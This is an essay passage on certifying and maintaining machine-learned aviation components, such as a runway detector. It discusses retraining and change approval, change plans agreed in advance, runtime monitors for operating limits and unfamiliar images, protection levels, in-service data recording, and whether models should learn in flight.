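The exception for parameter changes makes sense for a setting such as an altitude threshold, where engineers can test the function across the whole range. A company would have a weak case for calling a retrained network a minor change on the grounds that only its parameters are different. The weight estimator's engineers verified that their code would run properly for a range of parameters, but nobody can verify that every network in that range gives good answers.

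The night version of the runway detector is clearly a major change because it gives the aircraft a new capability. A retrained daytime version is harder to classify. Its code and purpose are the same, and its average accuracy may be higher, but it may fail at an airport where the old version worked. Until there is specific guidance, it seems safer to classify such a change as major unless the team can show that negative flips have no appreciable effect on safety.

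EASA's Issue 02 covers replacing or modifying an earlier model together with reusing one from another project. The applicant has to assess whether the model's intended behaviour, ODD, performance, documentation and development level suit the new application. This assessment would expose the problem with using a daytime detector at night, but it would be less effective for a retrained daytime version, which could meet every criterion and still make mistakes the old version didn't. Comparing its outputs with the old version's correct answers would catch these mistakes.

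In its 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and lists change management among the evidence authorities need. More detailed rules may come in EASA's second regulatory proposal, which, according to Ryan, had not appeared by September. The draft industry standard treats a deployed model as software, so the usual rules for modified software would presumably also apply.

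### Change plans agreed in advance

The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise planned changes to a medical device in advance, so the manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for each one. In a Predetermined Change Control Plan, the manufacturer describes the changes, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. These plans are meant to let manufacturers improve AI models repeatedly, including with data from real use. FDA (2024) traces the idea to a 2019 discussion paper.

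The security company Blue Goat Cyber explains that the plan is optional. The FDA's usual rules apply to any change the plan does not cover. Medical regulators in other countries are also working on how to manage AI after approval. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, covers devices throughout their lives.

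A plan for the daytime runway detector might include these terms:

- Developers may add images from the same camera and retrain the same network structure. They may not change the ODD, the camera or the runtime monitor.
- An independent group tests each version on sealed data. The version must meet the absolute limit on missed runways and a separate limit on negative flips in each condition.
- The version on the aircraft must give the same outputs as the trained model, and no failure that the developers have corrected may return.
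- The company sends the results to the authority before installation and keeps the previous version ready in case it has to go back.

The night version would fall outside this plan and need its own approval. The plan could cover a correction for low sun.

No aviation authority seems to have proposed such plans for learned components, but aviation already uses the principle. EASA publishes "standard changes" for smaller aircraft, which installers can make without individual approval if they follow the published method. It can also let an experienced design organisation approve certain kinds of major change itself. An authority could build on either arrangement, although neither was designed for a model whose answers may all change at once.

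One objection is that the authority would approve the tests before anyone knew the results, and a company under commercial pressure might then interpret a borderline result in its own favour. Clear numerical limits would make this harder, and the authority could reserve the right to inspect any update or suspend the plan.

A plan also covers only the problems that its writers thought of. If they never considered how wet runways reflect the sun, a new version could pass every test and still fail on a wet, sunlit runway. A conventional approval can miss the same problem, but an expert from the authority looks at each change and might ask about it. Under a plan, an expert might not look at the model for several versions.

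Small losses could also add up. If each version is allowed to detect runways at a rate 0.1 percentage points lower than the last, ten updates could lower the detection rate by a full percentage point without breaking the rule. The plan should therefore require the company to compare every version with the one the authority originally approved, as well as with an absolute safety limit. It also has to state how many versions the company can test before the sealed data need replacing.

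Faster approval may save less time in aviation than in medicine, because an airline may still wait weeks or years to install an update. Until it has updated every aircraft, its fleet will run more than one version, and pilots who move between aircraft would need to know where the versions behave differently. A sensible first trial would be a level D function whose software airlines can load quickly, since a mistake would have limited consequences and faster approval would make a noticeable difference.

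## Monitoring in service and using the data for the next version

A frozen model stays the same after it is installed, but the images it receives change. Airports repaint runways and replace lights, lenses get scratched, and airlines start flying to places the developers never photographed. Monitoring during a flight can alert the crew or a backup system to stop relying on the model. Developers can also use the monitoring records to decide what to improve in the next version.

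For the runway detector, engineers could watch the following:

| What is watched | Example of a warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input integrity | The camera keeps sending the same frame | A slight blur that builds up over months |
| ODD limits | The aircraft is rolling 15° where the limit is 10° | Conditions no sensor measures, such as haze |
| Unfamiliar inputs | The image is darker than nearly all the training images | An ordinary image that the model gets wrong |
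| Model confidence | The position of a runway corner is very uncertain | Confident mistakes |
| Other sensors | The camera and satellite positions differ by 60 metres | Errors that both sources share |
| Crew actions | Pilots keep switching the system off at one airport | Errors the pilots do not notice |

The last row needs careful interpretation because, as EASA warns, people may trust an AI system too much or too little. For example, a crew may leave the detector on without having confirmed that it is right.

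### Checking the ODD limits in flight

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, flew a drone that looks for people on its landing spot, as a future air taxi might. Its ODD monitor works as follows:

1. It reads the drone's position, speed and attitude from sensors that the neural network does not use.
2. It subtracts the height of the terrain, taken from a stored map, from the satellite altitude. This gives the height above the ground, which determines how large a person appears in the image.
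3. It compares the height, speed and camera angle with their limits, and the position with the boundary of the permitted area.
4. If any value is outside its limits, a switch marks the network's output as untrustworthy.

In the proposed design, a warning light then comes on and a counter shows how many images the monitor has rejected in the last 30 seconds. The pilot can still see the picture and decides whether to abort the landing. Torens and colleagues also suggest warning levels inside the limits, so the pilot has time to react before the drone leaves the ODD.

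The group made twelve flights, all but the first over mannequins. Six were deliberately flown too high, too low, too fast or with the camera tilted. The group labelled 587 of the 6,993 images by hand. Over all the flights, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 26% of its detections were false. Within the ODD, it found 87%, and 4% of its detections were false.

This is good evidence that the limits matter. But the network still missed about one mannequin in eight when every value was within limits, and the monitor cannot catch those misses. Torens and colleagues do not report how many correct results the monitor rejected, which an operator would need to know.

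### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A dirty lens breaks none of these limits, so the drone has a second monitor for the images themselves:

1. Before the flight, engineers calculate four properties of every training image. These are its brightness, its colour saturation, its entropy (a measure of how varied the grey levels are) and the share of its pixels that lie on edges.
2. They fit a curve to the distribution of each property and choose cut-offs beyond which there are too few training images to trust the network.
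3. In flight, the monitor calculates the same properties for each new image.
4. It flags the image if any property is beyond its cut-off.

To test this, the group stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge value never rose above 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 in the comparison images. Any cut-off between these two values would have caught every blurred image without a false alarm. The evidence is limited because it comes from one artificial fault on one flight, and the group looked for the difference afterwards.

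*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test of a runway detector, using 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in its training data. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there.

One monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude, and another checked the same four image properties. A third stored the ranges of the network's internal values on training images where the detector was right, and raised an alarm when new values fell outside those ranges. The percentages below are calculated from the published results.

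| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD limits | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because together they catch nearly as many errors as the sum of what each catches alone. But monitors that rejected images at random would show much the same pattern, and the first two did hardly better than chance, rejecting correct and incorrect results at almost the same rate. Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of the images, which lowered the error rate from 20.2% to 17.7% among those that remained. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that the availability is too low for safety-critical use.

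The group also damaged the images artificially. In the heaviest fog, the image-property monitor caught 96% of the errors but rejected 94% of the correct results. That rejection rate may be acceptable because this detector's ODD excludes fog. With a medium blur like frosted glass, the monitor caught only 16% of the errors and rejected 22% of the correct results. The monitor works when a fault changes one of the four image properties it measures, but developers cannot assume that every fault will.

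An ODD monitor is worth having even if it predicts errors poorly. Outside the ODD, the developers have no evidence that the model works, so a correct answer there is partly luck. The monitor's rules are also simple enough to verify with conventional methods.

### Why separate ranges are not enough

Both monitors check one value at a time, so they can accept a combination that never occurred in training. Suppose brighter training images nearly always have more edges, with a correlation of *ρ* = 0.9. A new image is two standard deviations above average in brightness but two below average in number of edges, perhaps because the sun is shining on haze. This combination is rare, even though neither value is rare by itself.

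Torens and colleagues also use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations into account. For two properties *x* and *y*, measured in standard deviations from their averages, it is

*D* = √((*x*² − 2*ρxy* + *y*²) / (1 − *ρ*²))

The hazy image has a distance of about 8.9. An image two standard deviations above average in both properties has a distance of 2.1, so a cut-off of 4 would separate them.

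This distance can also miss gaps in the training data. If the team trained the detector on day and night images but none from dusk, a dusk image would have close to average brightness, and both checks would accept it. The affinity score that Christensen and colleagues calculate from individual records should do better, because it depends on how close a new condition is to the recorded ones. It also falls gradually, so a monitor could warn the crew before the aircraft leaves the ODD. But the score needs conditions expressed as numbers, and nobody has a complete list of numbers that describe a photograph.

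### Confidence and consistency

A network's confidence is useful only if it matches how often and how badly the network is wrong. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that marks points on the runway and estimates the uncertainty of each position. The network is trained to make these estimates match its actual errors. The system then applies a consistency check borrowed from satellite navigation.

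Each of the four runway corners has two coordinates in the image, so the software has eight numbers from which to calculate six unknowns, the aircraft's position and orientation. It finds the position and orientation that fit the corners best, then measures the remaining mismatch relative to the stated uncertainties. If the mismatch is too large, at least one corner's coordinates are probably wrong.

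Some faults pass this check. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates a protection level, a limit that the true error should exceed only with a small, stated probability, even if a fault goes undetected. The system compares this with an alert limit, the largest error the operation can tolerate. If the protection level is 14 metres and the alert limit is 10 metres, the crew has to navigate by other instruments, even though the actual error may be only two metres.

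The calculation covers only the kinds of fault the designers listed, such as one misplaced corner. Bruvik and colleagues explain that without such a list the protection level would be infinite, because some faults cause no mismatch. For example, if the network marks the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, the corners fit together perfectly, but the calculated position is wrong by the distance between the runways. Comparing it with a satellite position would reveal this mistake.

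### What happens when only alarms are recorded

An aircraft can't easily keep all its data. A camera taking ten 2-megabyte images a second produces 2.4 gigabytes during a two-minute approach, so 100 aircraft each landing four times a day would produce nearly a terabyte daily. Recording twenty numbers at the same rate takes less than 0.1 megabytes per approach. It makes sense to keep the numbers from every approach and the images from only some.

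Keeping only the images that set off an alarm biases the data. At the rates Dario and colleagues measured with all three monitors, 10,000 images would produce 2,020 errors, of which 970 would raise an alarm and 1,050 would not. An airline that saved only the images with alarms would send back 4,080, most of which the detector had processed correctly. The developers would work on errors that the monitors already catch and never see the ones that reach the crew. They also could not calculate the detector's error rate.

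The airline can correct this by also saving a random sample of the images that caused no alarm. If it keeps 5% of them, it saves 296 images, including about 52 errors. Each saved image represents 20, so the airline would estimate about 1,040 silent errors, which is close to the true number.

A detector good enough to fly would make far fewer mistakes. If it made an undetected error on one approach in 10,000, the same fleet would have about 15 such errors a year, and a 5% sample would probably include at most one. The sample helps the team bound the error rate, but it provides few examples of errors. To find more, the airline could compare the camera and satellite positions after every flight and save the images where they differ by more than usual, even if no alarm went off. The aircraft would have to keep its images until that comparison was finished.

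### From the aircraft to the next dataset

This problem is worse for spacecraft engineers, because a small satellite may have little storage and only brief contact with the ground. In *Data Lifecycle Management in Evolving Input Distributions for Learning-based Aerospace Applications*, Banerjee, Sharma and colleagues (2022) tested a cycle in which a model flags unfamiliar inputs, software selects some of them, experts or another system label them, and engineers retrain the model in batches.

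Banerjee and colleagues estimate how much the label for each input would change the model, then choose a varied set whose combined effect is close to that of labelling everything. Selecting only the most uncertain inputs would often produce near-duplicates, such as 20 frames of the same lens flare. On simulated images of a satellite, with new backgrounds and faulty pixels, their method worked about as well as labelling every input, using half the labels. Results could be worse on real images, since people make mistakes when labelling them.

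For a runway detector, software could draft labels from the aircraft's recorded position by projecting the known corners of the runway into the image, as the LARD generator does for synthetic images. People would have to check these labels, because an error of a few metres in the satellite position shifts the label, and the detector would learn that error. Checking matters most where the camera and satellite disagree, since either could be wrong.

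It also helps to classify each recorded case before using it. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai and Adibhatla, 2023) sorts the data a model can meet in operation into categories and considers what each means for the model and the wider system. If a broken camera spoiled an image, the camera needs repair and the system probably needs a better integrity check. A clear image of a new kind of runway light may mean the ODD needs to change.

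The team should keep the random sample separate from the cases it selected for being difficult, because including those cases would distort an accuracy score. Part of the random sample can go straight into the sealed test set, as long as nobody puts other images from the same flights into the training data.

The airline and the manufacturer also have to agree on who controls the data. The airline operates the aircraft, while the manufacturer needs the images to improve a product that it may also sell to the airline's competitors. The time and the runway are enough to identify a flight, even if the crew's names are removed. The airline could replace the date and time with the sun's position and the weather, which are what the developers need. A contract should also prevent the airline from withholding records after an embarrassing event, since that would bias the dataset again.

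### Continuing safety assessment

In Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, EASA expects the safety assessment to continue after approval. Applicants have to decide in advance what data to record, then use it to check that their design assumptions still hold. For example, the target for Pai's sign detector is based on an aircraft meeting two "no entry" signs per flight. If an airline's routes average four, the allowable miss rate per sign must be halved.

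The objectives that Torens and colleagues quote from Issue 02 require the system to be able to monitor whether its inputs are within the planned ranges and distributions, and whether its outputs are within their limits for performance and confidence. It must also record enough data for investigators to explain its behaviour after a flight, and warn users of unsafe conditions in time for them to act.

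In its 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA suggests asking applicants, before discussing a detailed route to approval, how they will detect falling performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour in service. Asking this early should help with short cycles, because developers are more likely to get useful data if they design the recording before the aircraft flies.

The first approved system to need this kind of monitoring may be one that detects other aircraft. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said the system could be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service. It is unclear whether it was certified then.

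Airlines already have much of the organisation they would need for monitoring in service. In flight-data monitoring (FDM), software searches the records of routine flights for events such as unstable approaches, and analysts follow the trends. EASA's *Regular update of the air operations rules* (2024) proposes changes to strengthen these programmes in Europe. An airline could add the detector's version number, protection level, alarms and disagreement with the satellite position to the records it already analyses. Airlines also have experience from FDM of protecting crews, who may otherwise see monitoring as a way to blame them.

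Flight data monitoring (FDM) would not be enough on its own. It mainly handles numbers, so the images would need separate storage and a secure way off the aircraft. FDM analysts work for the airline and may not recognise a fault in a neural network. The manufacturer would have to combine the results from several airlines, since one airline might see a rare problem only once.

### Indicators for events that are too rare to count

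A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would have about four failures a year at the limit for level C and one every 27 years at the limit for level B. An airline that relies on serious events to detect that a model has become less safe will usually find out too late.

An airline can count leading indicators, which are events that happen more often than accidents and should become more common before one occurs. Suppose the camera and satellite positions normally differ by more than 20 metres on one approach in 1,000. A fleet that makes 12,000 approaches a month should see about 12 such cases. If the airline investigates whenever there are 20 or more in a month, it will investigate about once every four years even when the true rate hasn't changed. If the true rate doubles, the airline has about an 82% chance of noticing within a month.

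An indicator can rise even when the model is not at fault. More flights in snow could cause the increase, so analysts should compare similar conditions and count the approaches in each. A faulty satellite receiver could also cause it.

The opposite mistake, in which an indicator stays level while the risk grows, is more dangerous. It can happen when the indicator does not measure the new kind of error. Retraining makes this more likely, because a new version might disagree with the satellite less often but be further off when it does. The team should therefore check after each update whether the indicator still rises in simulations that lead to dangerous errors.

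When an indicator reveals a real problem, the corrected model may have to wait for maintenance visits. Meanwhile, the airline can protect passengers by immediately telling crews not to use the detector in low sun, for instance, and lift the restriction on each aircraft as it gets the new version. A gradual update also lets the airline compare the two versions. If half the fleet has the new version and both halves fly the same routes in the same month, the weather is unlikely to explain a difference between them.

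### Learning during operation

A model that learned in flight could change without going through these steps. EASA's proposed rules and the draft industry standard both exclude such models from safety-related systems. EASA's proposed Issue 03 includes reinforcement learning, but that does not by itself lift the exclusion, because a model can learn by trial and error in a simulator and then be frozen.

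The best argument for allowing a system to learn in service is that it could help in situations developers cannot prepare for. If part of a wing is damaged, the aircraft may respond to its controls in a way that no dataset covers, and an adaptive controller could help the pilot within seconds. NASA's flights with neural networks gave this some support, though the results were mixed. The system could also adjust as a particular camera ages. It can also seem odd to leave a known weakness in service for a year when the aircraft has the data to correct it.

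The main objection to letting models keep learning in service is that aircraft would soon no longer be using the model that was approved. A hundred aircraft that learned separately would have a hundred different models, and a safe year on one would be little evidence that the others were safe. After an accident, investigators would have to reconstruct the model as it was at that moment. Each model could also pick up new errors, and no one would independently test it before the next landing.

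The aircraft also has no right answers to learn from. It could use its satellite position as the label, but a faulty or falsified signal would then train the camera system to make the same error. The two sources would start to agree, and a monitor that compares them would miss the error when the crew needed a warning. Runtime assurance could limit the harm if the monitor and backup did not depend on anything the model had learned, but it would not make the model more reliable.

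The case for letting a runway detector learn in flight seems weak, because the airline can restrict its use while the developers retrain it, and the aircraft has other ways to land. The case is stronger for a system that controls a damaged aircraft, where there is no time to retrain on the ground and doing nothing may be more dangerous than adapting. Even there, engineers could start by letting the system adjust only a few parameters within ranges they have already tested. Banerjee and colleagues chose batch updates even for satellites, which are much harder to reach than an airliner, partly because each new version needs adequate testing.
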